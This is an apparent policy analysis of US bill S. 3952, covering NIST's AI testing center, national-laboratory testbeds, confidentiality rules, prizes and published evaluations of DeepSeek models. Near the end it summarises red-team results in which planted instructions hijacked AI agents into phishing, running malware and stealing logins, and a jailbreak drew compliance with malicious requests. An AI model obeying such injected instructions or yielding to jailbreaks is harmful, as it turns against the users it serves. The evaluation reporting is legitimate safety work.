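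The definition of control may be too narrow. It closely follows the rules for government contractors that handle secrets. An entity counts as controlled only if a foreign government has power over it that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information, or that could harm the entity's work on a contract requiring such access. A robotics startup partly owned by a Chinese state fund might do no classified work, so on a literal reading the ban might not apply to it, which is surely not what the sponsors want.

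The bill doesn't define "resources" either. The center can't stop readers in Beijing from seeing guidelines on its public website, so the ban presumably covers things like staff help, testing services and membership in the consortium. The center could still test Chinese models, because the ban restricts only what foreign-controlled entities can get from the center.

### No new enforcement power

A clause in the bill prevents the new section from expanding the enforcement powers of NIST's director. The center could not demand a model, inspect a company's records, delay a release or fine anyone.

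But the clause applies only to the new section and only to NIST's director, so it would not prevent the indirect effects that worried Cruz in 2024, such as a regulator relying on one of the center's tests.

Function A would also limit the center to using publicly available or volunteered information when it assesses systems. Even without the enforcement clause, this wording would give the center no right to a developer's private information.

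### The company decides what is confidential

The confidentiality clause could affect the center's daily work more than the enforcement clause, because it changes something. It has three parts.

The first exempts material from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records, if the company that contributed the material labels it confidential. The company would not have to give a reason, and the label would not expire.

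Existing law protects trade secrets and confidential business information from such requests. But a journalist who doubts that a document qualifies can sue, and the agency must then justify withholding it. The bill would use a different exemption, for material that another statute specifically protects. Under that exemption, it seems the company's own label would be enough to withhold a document, and a court would have little to check.

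The second part limits access to a company's confidential content to "the private sector person and the Center". Read literally, this excludes every other agency and even the rest of NIST. That reading is in tension with the bill's instruction that the center carry out its functions in coordination with NIST's laboratories. The matching clause for the testbed program would let all of NIST see the material.

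It is also tighter than current practice. Developers often give the center models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models are capable of. NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part in this testing. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from different agencies that the center convenes. The bill makes no exception for these evaluators. A company could presumably agree to share its material more widely, since it decides what is confidential, but then the company, not the center, would choose which parts of the government see it.

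The third part allows, but does not require, NIST's director to share "aggregated, deidentified information" with companies, the public and other agencies.

There is a good argument for strong protection of developers' secrets. The center relies on developers to share information voluntarily, and they could stop if they feared that rivals would get it. A promise in statute is also more reliable than one in an agreement that the next administration might handle differently. But the bill makes no exception for emergencies. The sponsors could have kept most of this benefit with a narrower clause, such as one that let officials with security clearances see evidence of a serious danger.

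### What if the center found something dangerous?

Suppose a developer gives the center an unreleased model and marks everything about it confidential. The center's testers find that the model can break into the control software that many electricity companies use. They also find that simply rewording a request for such an attack gets past the safeguards planned for the model's release.

The center couldn't require the developer to do anything. It could tell the developer about the flaw, help fix it and test the model again. Most developers would probably want to fix a flaw like this, if only because their reputation would suffer if someone exploited it. But the developer would be free to release the model without fixing it.

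Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, would not fill the gap. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order, signed on June 2, 2026, expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

What the center could tell other agencies depends on the meaning of "confidential content", which the bill does not define. The limit on access applies to content that the developer "voluntarily provided". If the center's staff discovered that a model can attack grid software, the developer would have provided the model but not that finding. On this reading, the center could warn the Department of Homeland Security about the flaw, as long as it did not pass on the model or the developer's documents.

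The opposite reading is also reasonable. A useful warning might have to explain how the safeguards work and why they fail, which the developer would consider secret. If the center were already free to share its findings, the bill would have less need for a provision allowing it to share aggregated and deidentified information. NIST's lawyers would have reason to be careful, because federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can face criminal charges.

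If the lawyers took the cautious view, the center could give other agencies only a general warning, perhaps that some advanced models can now attack grid software. Even that might be difficult, because so few companies build models this capable that readers might guess which one the center meant, and because a finding about one model isn't really an aggregate. With only a general warning, the people who protect the grid would not know which model to worry about or when it was coming out.

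Other agencies might learn about the danger by a different route. Executive Order 14409 also set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their release to selected "trusted partners". The bill's confidentiality clause would not cover a copy that the developer gave directly to the NSA. But this route is also voluntary, and it is for cyber capabilities, so it might miss other dangers the center had found, such as the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

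**What could it publish?** The center would not have to publish anything, but it could publish general advice for electricity companies or a new method for testing whether models can attack control systems. It probably could not describe the developer's confidential material, and on the cautious reading it could not name the model. A journalist who requested the test report would probably not get the parts the developer had marked confidential.

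Once the model was on sale, the center's testers could use the public version like any other customer, reproduce the flaw and publish the result, because function A covers publicly available information. They would need to show that they had not relied on what the developer told them in confidence. By then, anyone else with access to the model could also have found the flaw.

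## How would the testbeds at the national laboratories work?

Section 102 of S. 3952 covers most of the weapons and hacking tests missing from the bill's list of functions for the center. It would give NIST and the Department of Energy a year from enactment to set up a joint testbed program, in coordination with the National Science Foundation (NSF). Sections 103 to 105 would add a materials-science project, rules on payment and a progress report.

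NIST needs a partner because it lacks the Energy Department's equipment and classified facilities. The department has seventeen national laboratories, which work on everything from basic physics to nuclear weapons. The laboratories operated four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers when the two agencies signed the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) on AI testing. NSF would contribute its National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

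The program would support partnerships among laboratories, agencies and companies of all sizes to test AI systems and look for security holes in them. The results are meant to inform standards and encourage a "third-party ecosystem" of testers independent of the developers. The bill would not accredit these testers or give them a right to see anyone's model. Some outside work has started without the bill. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made with the center to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

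### Cheap tests and expensive tests

NIST and the Energy Department would have to develop automated, reproducible tests as far as practicable. When software runs and scores a test, testers can repeat it on every new version of a model. Some dangers are hard to test this way. For example, to learn whether a chatbot helps novices grow a virus, testers may have to watch novices work with a harmless virus for weeks.

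The agencies would also have to work out how much computing power tests need, look for ways to reduce it and, where feasible, design tests of high, medium and low computational intensity. The bill does not define these levels. For a model that might attack computer networks, a low-intensity test could be a few hundred questions about known software flaws. In a medium-intensity test, the model might spend an afternoon trying to break into one badly protected server. In a high-intensity test, many copies of the model might spend days attacking a replica of a company's whole network.

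A small company could afford the questions, and testers could take a high score as a sign that the expensive test was worth running. But a low score would be weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails on its first attempt at a break-in may succeed on its hundredth. Any resulting standard should therefore require testers to report both the score and how much computing power they used.

The agencies would also have to organize a hackathon where participants would look for security weaknesses in AI systems. The bill would not require them to open it to the public or hold it more than once. Outsiders often try attacks that a system's designers never considered, so a public event would probably find more weaknesses. But it would be a poor place to test an unreleased model or anything involving weapons.

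Within the larger program, the agencies would run a voluntary test program for companies that sell foundation models and companies that build those models into robots or virtual agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). It would cover models that work with text, images, audio, video, software code or a mixture of these. Many companies besides the large developers that have testing agreements with the center could ask for a test, such as a maker of warehouse robots.

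Makers of agents and robots could take part, but the program would let them test only "foundation models", not whole products. A warehouse robot's safety depends on its sensors, speed limits and emergency stop as well as its model. NIST could still test the complete robot under the larger program, which covers AI systems of every kind.

### The priority risks

The U.S. Senate's print lists the subjects that the agencies would have to put first:

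- autonomous offensive cyber capabilities, meaning a model's ability to attack computers without a person directing each step;
- cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI software "and beyond";
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with threats to critical infrastructure and energy security;
- any other capability that either agency considers necessary.

The bill calls all of these "security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems", which is confusing because a model that is very hard to hack can still be very good at hacking. The agencies would need to test for both properties, and the list is broad enough to allow that.

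The bill is weaker on models trained mainly on biological sequences. These models learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, and some can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. When such models could help create a pandemic or a biological weapon, the agencies would have to "take under consideration" whether their tests apply to them, but could meet that requirement without doing anything further. Tests designed for chatbots would often be useless, since many of these models cannot answer a question in English. Testers would have to judge whether a proposed sequence would work, and making a dangerous one to find out would create the hazard they were trying to prevent.

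### Why some tests need classified laboratories

The agencies could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories "if necessary", or set up new ones. Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons clearly requires classified testbeds. If a tester asks a model how to fix a flaw in a bomb design, only someone who knows how real weapons work can tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently, and much of that knowledge is secret. The answer key would also be a partial guide to building a bomb. Even a published score could be dangerous if it confirmed which of the model's answers were right.

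Secrecy matters less in biology, where much of the relevant science is in public journals. Cyber tests fall in between. Staff wouldn't need a clearance to work on a mock water utility built from public manuals, but a test that uses unrepaired flaws in real equipment would give attackers a list of targets if it leaked.

Under the 2024 agreement between the agencies, the Energy Department leads nuclear and radiological tests, both classified and unclassified, and also carries out chemical and biological tests. NIST leads unclassified tests for chemical, biological and cyber threats, and for models that act autonomously or escape human control. NIST staff can learn classified results only if they have a clearance and a need to know.

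A national security memorandum from the Biden administration also put the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear risk, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten national laboratories as founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center chairs. Its members agreed to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The center's May 2026 agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST, so classified testing does not depend on the bill.

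The bill's cyber testing would overlap with the National Security Agency (NSA) assessments under Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes federally funded research centers as independent assessors because they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would judge. Most of the national laboratories are such centers, so the bill's program could provide an outside check. But the bill does not mention the NSA or give laboratory scientists access to the agency's benchmark.

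### Laboratory testers might not be allowed to see the model

The program's confidentiality clause could make much of this testing unworkable. Only the company and "the Institute", which means NIST, would have access to the company's confidential material. The clause leaves out the Energy Department, which would jointly run the program, and its laboratories, which would do many of the tests.

If a developer submitted an unreleased model with its safeguards removed and marked it confidential, the clause, read literally, would forbid NIST from passing it to nuclear weapons scientists at Los Alamos, because Los Alamos is not part of NIST. The scientists who could recognize a dangerous answer would then have no access to the model.

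There are three ways around this, each with a drawback. The company could agree to give the laboratory access. This would probably be the usual solution, but it would give the company a veto over who tests its model. NIST's staff could run the model themselves on a laboratory's computers, but they would still need the laboratory's experts to judge the answers. Or the laboratory could wait until the model is released to the public, but that would be late to find a flaw.

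The omission looks like a drafting mistake, because the next paragraph of the bill would let both the NIST director and the Energy secretary release aggregated, deidentified information, which the Energy secretary could do only with access to it. The 2024 agreement handles the problem better. Under it, NIST negotiates with companies for access on behalf of both departments, NIST and the laboratories can exchange information as needed, and their lawyers negotiate protection for proprietary material. The sponsors could fix the clause by adding the Energy Department and the participating laboratories.

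A laboratory would also have trouble sharing its findings with the company. If it found that a model had worked out a secret detail of weapon design, the laboratory could not explain the detail to engineers who lack security clearances. It might have to tell them only that a certain kind of question needs a stronger safeguard.

### Who pays for the laboratories

Section 104 would require anyone who used the Energy Department's computers, testbeds or experts for this work to reimburse the department under a written agreement. If a test took $2 million worth of supercomputer and staff time, NIST would have to pay for it from a budget that the bill does not increase.

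This could leave NIST worse off than it is now. Under the 2024 agreement, each department pays its own costs, and the Energy Department promises its "best effort" to meet NIST's requests for computing time. But that promise isn't binding and depends on the department having time and staff to spare. Laboratory managers may be more willing to assign good people to testing if someone else pays for them.

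Section 104 would let "the Secretary" waive reimbursement, but it does not define which secretary. Section 102 uses the term for the Energy secretary, though only within that section. A waiver would have to help carry out the Commerce Department's missions, which might suggest the Commerce secretary. The Energy secretary is still the more sensible reading, because otherwise Commerce could waive its own payments to another department.

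A separate provision would bar the Commerce secretary, NIST, the center and NSF from using the "monetary resources" of the Energy Department or its laboratories. So with a waiver, the Energy Department could give NIST free supercomputer time, but NIST could not spend the department's money to hire testers.

Section 104 would also require the Commerce secretary to make sure that the testing does not duplicate the work of the laboratories or "relevant industries". Avoiding waste is reasonable, but a strict reading of this provision could rule out some of the most useful tests. Independent testing often means repeating what a developer has already done, because the developer has an interest in the result.

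### The materials testbed and the Genesis Mission

Section 103 would let the Commerce and Energy departments use the testbed program for materials science, energy storage and advanced manufacturing. The section has little to do with finding dangerous capabilities. One method it mentions is the autonomous laboratory, in which AI chooses an experiment, robots carry it out and the result guides the next choice. Such a laboratory could test hundreds of battery materials with little human help.

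The project would be optional. If the departments went ahead, they would have to support the work with software tools and methods for measuring uncertainty. They would also have to produce benchmark data, tools for comparing models and guides to best practice. They could use existing manufacturing programs as well as the laboratories.

The government already has a much larger project of this kind, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to use AI in science. It began at the Energy Department, and by July 2026 it had more than 15 agencies and more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Technology companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also contributing AI tools and computing credits, which FedScoop's *Tech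 sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026) put at $2.4 billion across the sector.

The Genesis Mission's planned platform would combine datasets, AI models, supercomputers and autonomous laboratories. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the Energy Department had awarded $320 million to develop it, and that most of the department's money for the mission came from its regular annual budget.

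NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science agreed on August 4, 2026, to work together on biotechnology, quantum science and the design and discovery of materials, so NIST is already doing much of what section 103 would permit. NIST also has two projects with the nonprofit MITRE. One is meant to use AI to increase drone production capacity tenfold in two years. The other is meant to build AI agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water plants and repair the damage.

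NIST's announcement of the new agreement does not mention testing frontier models. That work falls under a separate 2024 agreement, and *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) describes both. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) show that the Genesis Mission has teams for "Model Evaluation" and "Safety and Security", but these teams belong to a consortium that develops the mission's own models.

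The mission could make safety testing harder, because both need the laboratories' supercomputers and AI experts. The bill would not reserve computing time for tests. A laboratory director with a White House deadline for a scientific project might well make NIST wait.

### What the program would add

In July 2026, a part of NIST outside the center also launched a public testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation, which resembles the less expensive part of the bill's program. It tests models on data that their developers have never seen, so the models cannot have trained on the answers. Outside organizations can supply a dataset and a task, developers can submit models, and NIST scores every model on the same data in the same way.

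The service is still small. NIST said at the launch that it began with three image-analysis tests and results from one model. In its road map, NIST (2026) foresees hundreds of fully automated tests and a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty. NIST plans to make the service secure enough for sensitive government data but not for classified data, so it would not replace the national laboratories.

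Section 102 would let the agencies use an existing program and direct them to use existing solutions wherever practicable. They could do much of the work due within one year by combining NIST's new service with the tests that the center and the laboratories already run. This would save time and money, but it could also let them satisfy the law without doing much more testing.

The bill would mainly create a legal duty for NIST and the Energy Department to keep working together, even if their leaders lost interest. The 2024 agreement binds neither department. It runs for five years from August 2024, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. The bill would also require them to open the program to smaller companies and makers of agents and robots, and to design tests that companies without a supercomputer can run.

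Like the center's testing, the program would be voluntary for companies. Section 102 states that nothing in it requires anyone to disclose information, including trade secrets.

### The reports and the end date

The bill requires only one progress report, due to Congress within a year of enactment. The report would have to describe the reimbursement agreements, their total value and the schedules for the work. The agencies would have the same year to set up the program, so the report might arrive before they had tested anything.

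Within three years of the program's start, NIST and the Energy Department would have to evaluate whether it had encouraged partnerships and helped the public and private sectors adopt AI. Neither measure covers whether the tests worked, so the program could do well on both even if it missed a model that could help make nerve gas. The agencies would also have to send Congress their findings about the program. These could cover the quality of the tests, but the bill does not require that.

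The program would end seven years after enactment, while the center has no end date. If the agencies took the full year to start, they would have six years for testing, with the evaluation due about halfway through. The materials project would presumably end too, since it depends on the program.

The end date applies to "the requirements of this section", so the limit on who may see companies' confidential material seems to expire then too. Most models would be obsolete by that time, but a developer's explanation of how its safeguards work might not be. A company considering joining in the sixth year would want to know what would protect that explanation in the eighth.

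## What else does the bill order?

Apart from the center and the testbeds, S. 3952 mostly orders lists, plans and reports. These would come from the White House science office, several departments and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The sections on datasets and prizes could cost the most, but they would only require officials to choose priorities, not fund them.

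| Section | What officials must do | What they may do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111: alliances | Seek alliances on AI standards; set entry criteria | Admit China, but only after a finding on its trade record | No deadline |
| 121: obstacles | Report on federal rules that impede AI innovation | Nothing optional | 1 year |
| 201: data | List priorities, including 20 datasets; report to Congress | Create or improve the datasets | No deadline for the list; 1 year for the report |
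| 202: prizes | Choose topics; write problem statements and judging rules; study whether prizes work | Offer prizes | Ends after 5 years |

### An alliance on standards

Under section 111, the under secretary of commerce who runs NIST would have to seek "alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments. One aim is to persuade international standards organizations to adopt technical standards developed in the United States. The partners would also share research data and expertise, work out how to keep AI models secure, and protect university research from foreign adversaries. The under secretary would only have to try, and would not break the law if no other government wanted to join.

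In the bill's first version, from April 2024, the sponsors wanted governments to cooperate on the "coherent global application of artificial intelligence safety standards", according to the U.S. Congress print. The committee replaced that goal with promoting American standards, and the 2026 sponsors kept the change.

A country would have to meet several conditions to join:

- a high level of scientific and technological advancement;
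- support for World Trade Organization (WTO) principles on how to write standards, such as openness and consensus;
- sufficient protection of intellectual property, safety standards and ways of managing risk;
- export controls and research security measures that it coordinates with others.

These conditions would exclude many poorer countries, although the bill would let the United States work with emerging economies separately. The Commerce, Energy and State secretaries would set the criteria with "the Director", a term the section does not define. In the April 2024 text, it meant the head of the White House science office. The committee deleted that definition the same year but kept the term, and the original meaning is still the most sensible reading.

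The sponsors promise more in their publicity than this section contains. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a "multilateral research collaboration" among scientific and academic institutions around the world. The April 2024 bill had a separate section requiring the National Science Foundation to support such work, but the committee cut it. Only one line about research remains, among the alliance's aims.

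### Why China could not join

China could not join until the US trade representative found that it had "come into compliance" with the commitments it made on entering the WTO in 2001. The finding would have to appear in an annual report that Congress already requires. The commitments are very broad. The trade representative's *Request for Comments and Notice of Public Hearing Concerning China's Compliance With WTO Commitments* (2026), issued in August to prepare the next report, lists tariffs, subsidies, government procurement, intellectual property and the rule of law, among other subjects.

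Such a finding is very unlikely soon. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Predatory Chinese Trade Practices May Require Extra WTO Responses, USTR Says* describes an annual report that called China's compliance record "poor". When USTR (2025) announced the report for 2024, it quoted Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, as saying that China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" after 23 years of WTO membership. The Trump administration's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still has a section headed "China's Non-Market Economy".

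The test also has little to do with AI. The 2025 report covers pork, cosmetics and films as well as technology transfer. China could agree to strict safety testing of its most capable models and still fail the test because of its farm subsidies. If it passed, four senior officials would have to justify cooperation to Congress, assess the risk of losing technology and explain how they would handle human rights concerns.

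The exclusion of China applies only to alliances formed under this section, so it would not stop American diplomats from discussing AI accidents with Chinese officials. The bill also states that it does not prohibit anyone from taking part in an international standards body, where American and Chinese engineers could still negotiate the same standards. China is the only country the bill excludes by name, though Russia, Iran and North Korea would presumably fail the other conditions.

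### A report about obstacles

Section 121 would give GAO a year to report on "regulatory impediments to innovation" in AI. The report would have to include:

- significant examples of federal laws and regulations that directly affect AI innovation, including the ability of companies of all sizes to compete;
- an evaluation of the government's progress in adopting AI and using it to improve public services;
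- examples of AI helping agencies serve the public, including by fighting fraud, and ways to expand its use;
- examples of infrastructure and energy rules that "unduly burden" AI systems;
- any recommendations GAO has for increasing the rate of innovation.

The section's heading refers to identifying "risks and obstacles", but the required contents cover only obstacles and adoption. Suppose an environmental review delays a data center by eight months and leads the company to install quieter, cleaner generators. GAO would have to consider the delay, but the section doesn't explicitly require it to count the benefit to the neighbors. GAO also wouldn't have to look for places where a missing rule leaves people unprotected.

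GAO could still do some of this. Its auditors can't decide whether a burden is undue without asking what the rule achieves, and a careful report would probably weigh a rule's benefits against its burdens. The sponsors' April 2024 bill also required GAO to assess the difficulties agencies face in enforcing the laws it identified, but the committee removed that requirement.

GAO would also have to account for the effect of voluntary standards developed with federal help, including the center's own guidelines. If large customers started to insist on those guidelines, small companies might find it hard to pay for tests that the law doesn't require. Congress could use GAO's findings, but agencies would not have to follow its recommendations.

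### Twenty datasets

Section 201 would require the director of the White House science office to list priorities for federal investment in public, curated data for training and evaluating AI. Curated data has generally been cleaned, labeled and documented. For example, thirty years of crop photographs would be much less useful for teaching a model to recognize wheat rust if nobody had recorded which plants were sick.

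The director would have to favor data that serves the public interest, data from federally funded science, and data that companies are unlikely to pay for. The public could comment before the list was final. The director would also have to consider whether the data represents the whole US population and whether releasing it could threaten national security.

The director would have to name 20 priority datasets from federally funded research, though this rule may be a drafting error. The 2024 version called for 20 datasets that would probably not exist without federal money. The 2026 sponsors added federally funded research as a new category just before that one, which changed the numbering. They didn't update the cross-reference, so it now points to the new category.

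If this was a mistake, it matters because the original rule would have favored data that nobody else would collect, such as recordings of a language with few speakers. Data from federal research usually exists already, even if badly organized.

The 2026 bill would not require anyone to create or improve the 20 datasets. The committee that coordinates federal AI work "may" start projects or use existing ones, and an agency that chose to create or improve a dataset would have to make it available to its data inventory. The April 2024 bill, by contrast, required agencies to award grants or offer other incentives for this work if Congress provided the money. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary overstates the duty in the 2026 bill when it says the bill directs science agencies to make curated datasets available.

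**Privacy and security limits.** The work would have to comply with federal privacy law, including the standards for the National Secure Data Service, a program for linking government data safely. Removing names from medical scans may not hide a patient's identity if the files also show the patient's age, hometown and rare disease. The White House would have to recommend ways for the National Science Foundation to provide secure computing environments for restricted data. There, a researcher could train a model on the scans without being able to download them.

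Agencies could withhold information from a public dataset, and the bill would not require anyone to disclose trade secrets. It would also forbid sharing data with any country that the Commerce secretary finds to be acting against US national security or foreign policy. The ban is hard to reconcile with publishing the data online, since people in that country could download it. It probably makes sense only for direct transfers between governments.

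Section 301 would require everything done under the bill to follow existing research security law, including rules on disclosing outside funding in applications for federal research awards. Those rules already apply to federal research, so this section would change little.

Public data also has a drawback for testing, because developers could train their models on it. The White House would do better to publish the training data and keep some of the evaluation data secret, as NIST does in its new testing service, but the bill does not distinguish between the two kinds of data.

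### Prizes that nobody has to offer

Section 202 concerns "grand challenges", competitions that pay whoever solves a defined problem. The White House science office would have to draw up a list of priorities, review it every year and update it as needed. The heads of NIST and the Pentagon's research agency, among others, would have to choose challenges too. For each challenge, the science office would have to publish a problem statement, a measure of success and a way of checking entries.

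Offering the prizes would be optional. The White House "may" set up a program within a year, and the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation "may" run competitions if Congress provides money for them. The government could satisfy the law by publishing carefully defined problems online without offering a prize for solving them. The April 2024 bill, however, required agencies to run competitions or make similar investments when they had the money, with at least three announcements within a year of the list.

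The permission adds little. The head of any federal agency has been able to run prize competitions since 2010, according to *Federal Prize Competitions*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. Agencies can also accept prize money from companies, nonprofits and state governments. Section 202 would mainly add a shared list of AI problems and a duty to define them well.

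The bill suggests fourteen priorities, none of them compulsory. Several concern AI safety:

- interpretability, or working out how a model produces its outputs;
- control and steerability, or keeping a model's behavior within the limits people set;
- robustness against foreign adversaries;
- methods to prevent malicious use of AI.

Other suggestions include better microelectronics, lower energy use, ship propulsion, robot-run laboratories, fentanyl detection at the border and replacing outdated government software. An administration could spend all the prize money on these rather than on safety.

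As under existing law, only US citizens and permanent residents could win prizes as individuals, and a winning company would have to be incorporated and mainly based in the United States. The bill would also require all research for the competitions to take place in the country. A doctoral student on a visa could not win a prize as an individual but could work for a company that won one.

The section would expire five years after enactment. If the White House took the full year to set up its program, about four years would remain for competitions, which may not be enough for the hardest problems on the list.

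### Do federal prizes work?

The Congressional Research Service found "limited information" on whether federal prizes spur innovation and reported that few had been systematically evaluated. Even so, agencies' use of them grew. Competitions under the 2010 law offered $247,000 in fiscal year 2011 and more than $37 million in 2018, when the median prize was $80,000.

The main argument for prizes is that the government pays only for success. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. No vehicle finished, so the agency kept the prize money. Prizes can also attract people who would never apply for a federal grant, and the sponsor doesn't have to guess which team has the best idea.

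But the contestants carry the risk, and a team without savings or investors may not be able to work for years on the chance of winning. The research service cites a 1999 National Academy of Engineering report, which warned that badly designed contests can discourage unorthodox approaches. It also quotes a 2018 article, which found that well-designed federal contests can produce both small and radical advances, though they seemed to help science and technology more than commercial progress.

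Prizes therefore suit some of the bill's topics better than others. Judges can hide fentanyl in test packages and count how many a scanner finds. It is harder to judge whether someone has explained how a model works. Judges could train a model with a secret flaw and reward the first team to find it, but a method that finds a planted flaw might still miss a natural one. Grants are probably better for basic research. An $80,000 prize would mean little to a leading AI developer, though it could matter to a university team.

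Section 202 would order GAO to look for better evidence, starting with a study of federal prizes in general. GAO would examine whether the winning technology would have appeared anyway, whether the prize sped it up, and whether a grant or contract would have worked as well. The sponsors took these questions almost word for word from the Congressional Research Service. GAO would have about eighteen months to report.

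A second study would examine the bill's own prize competitions. That report would be due 180 days after enactment, but the White House would have a year to set up its program, so GAO might have to evaluate the competitions before they exist.

### Errors that need correcting

Section 201 would let agencies supply datasets to a national research program "in accordance with Executive Order 14110", a Biden order that Trump revoked. The same section requires officials to consider the priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan, so the sponsors did update part of it. The reference to "any successor program" probably limits the practical harm of citing a revoked order.

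The U.S. Senate print has several other errors in these sections:

- **A committee that has ended.** The White House would have to consult the Advisory Committee on Data for Evidence Building. The U.S. Code ended that committee within two years of its first meeting, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis dates the publication of its final report to October 2022.
- **A committee that never existed.** GAO would send its prize studies to the Senate's "Committee on Science, Space, and Technology", which is a House committee. The Senate Commerce Committee, which is handling the bill, is not on the list.
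- **Circular and wrong references.** GAO's recommendations on obstacles would have to rest partly on the paragraph that asks for the recommendations. The prize section refers to its rules on reports for the rules on who can enter.
- **An optional program called "required".** The White House "may" create the prize program, but the next paragraph describes it as required.

Most of these errors date from the committee's 2024 rewrite. Congress could correct them with a few technical amendments, but it would first have to decide which 20 datasets it meant and whether it wants agencies to offer prizes.

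## Is voluntary testing enough?

Voluntary testing has worked well when the developer wanted to fix the problem. Government testers have built a working attack from flaws that a developer's engineers had dismissed, and the developer quickly fixed them. But outsiders can't tell how often a company has withheld a model or released one despite a warning, because the center has published little about the unreleased models it tests. When the Commerce Department decided in June 2026 that two Anthropic models were a security risk, it used export controls against the company, even though Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the center.

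### The agreements with developers

The center has announced agreements with five American developers. It signed the first two when it was called the AI Safety Institute and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported.

| Announced | Developers | What the center gets |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release, for testing and research |
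| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation before release, assessment after release and other research |

These terms give the companies a lot of discretion. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with weakened safeguards, but not that they always do. In its May announcement, NIST did not mention any duty to submit every major model or to give testers a minimum number of days. It described the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. That flexibility helps the testers but makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has kept its agreement. Meta is not in either announcement.

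### What the published evaluations found

Since September 2025 the center has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, mostly open-weight ones that anyone can download and run. The agreements with American companies probably still helped, because the two most recent evaluations compared the Chinese models with American ones that had some safeguards switched off, and the public can't get those versions.

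The first evaluation covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

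The security results were worse for DeepSeek. The testers planted malicious instructions to see whether AI agents would abandon the user's task and follow them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

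The results support the conclusion that these three models were easier to misuse than the American models in the test. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, concluding that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The results don't show how often attackers hijack DeepSeek agents in real offices. The 12-fold ratio is also hard to interpret because NIST's summary omits the underlying rates, which could be 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%.

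The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is a better example of what independent testing adds. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The center had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The table gives some of the scores.

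| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software problems | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
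| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 scored close to the American models on several well-known public tests but far below them on the two that developers could not easily have trained on. Having seen the questions in training may explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because the hacking puzzles are public and DeepSeek V4 trailed by even more on them.

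The center combined the scores using a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and it estimates both from the models' right and wrong answers. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On the center's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

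The eight-month lag is therefore an average across five fields, which the center weighted equally. The lag is much smaller in mathematics and may be larger in hacking, where the center estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the puzzles.

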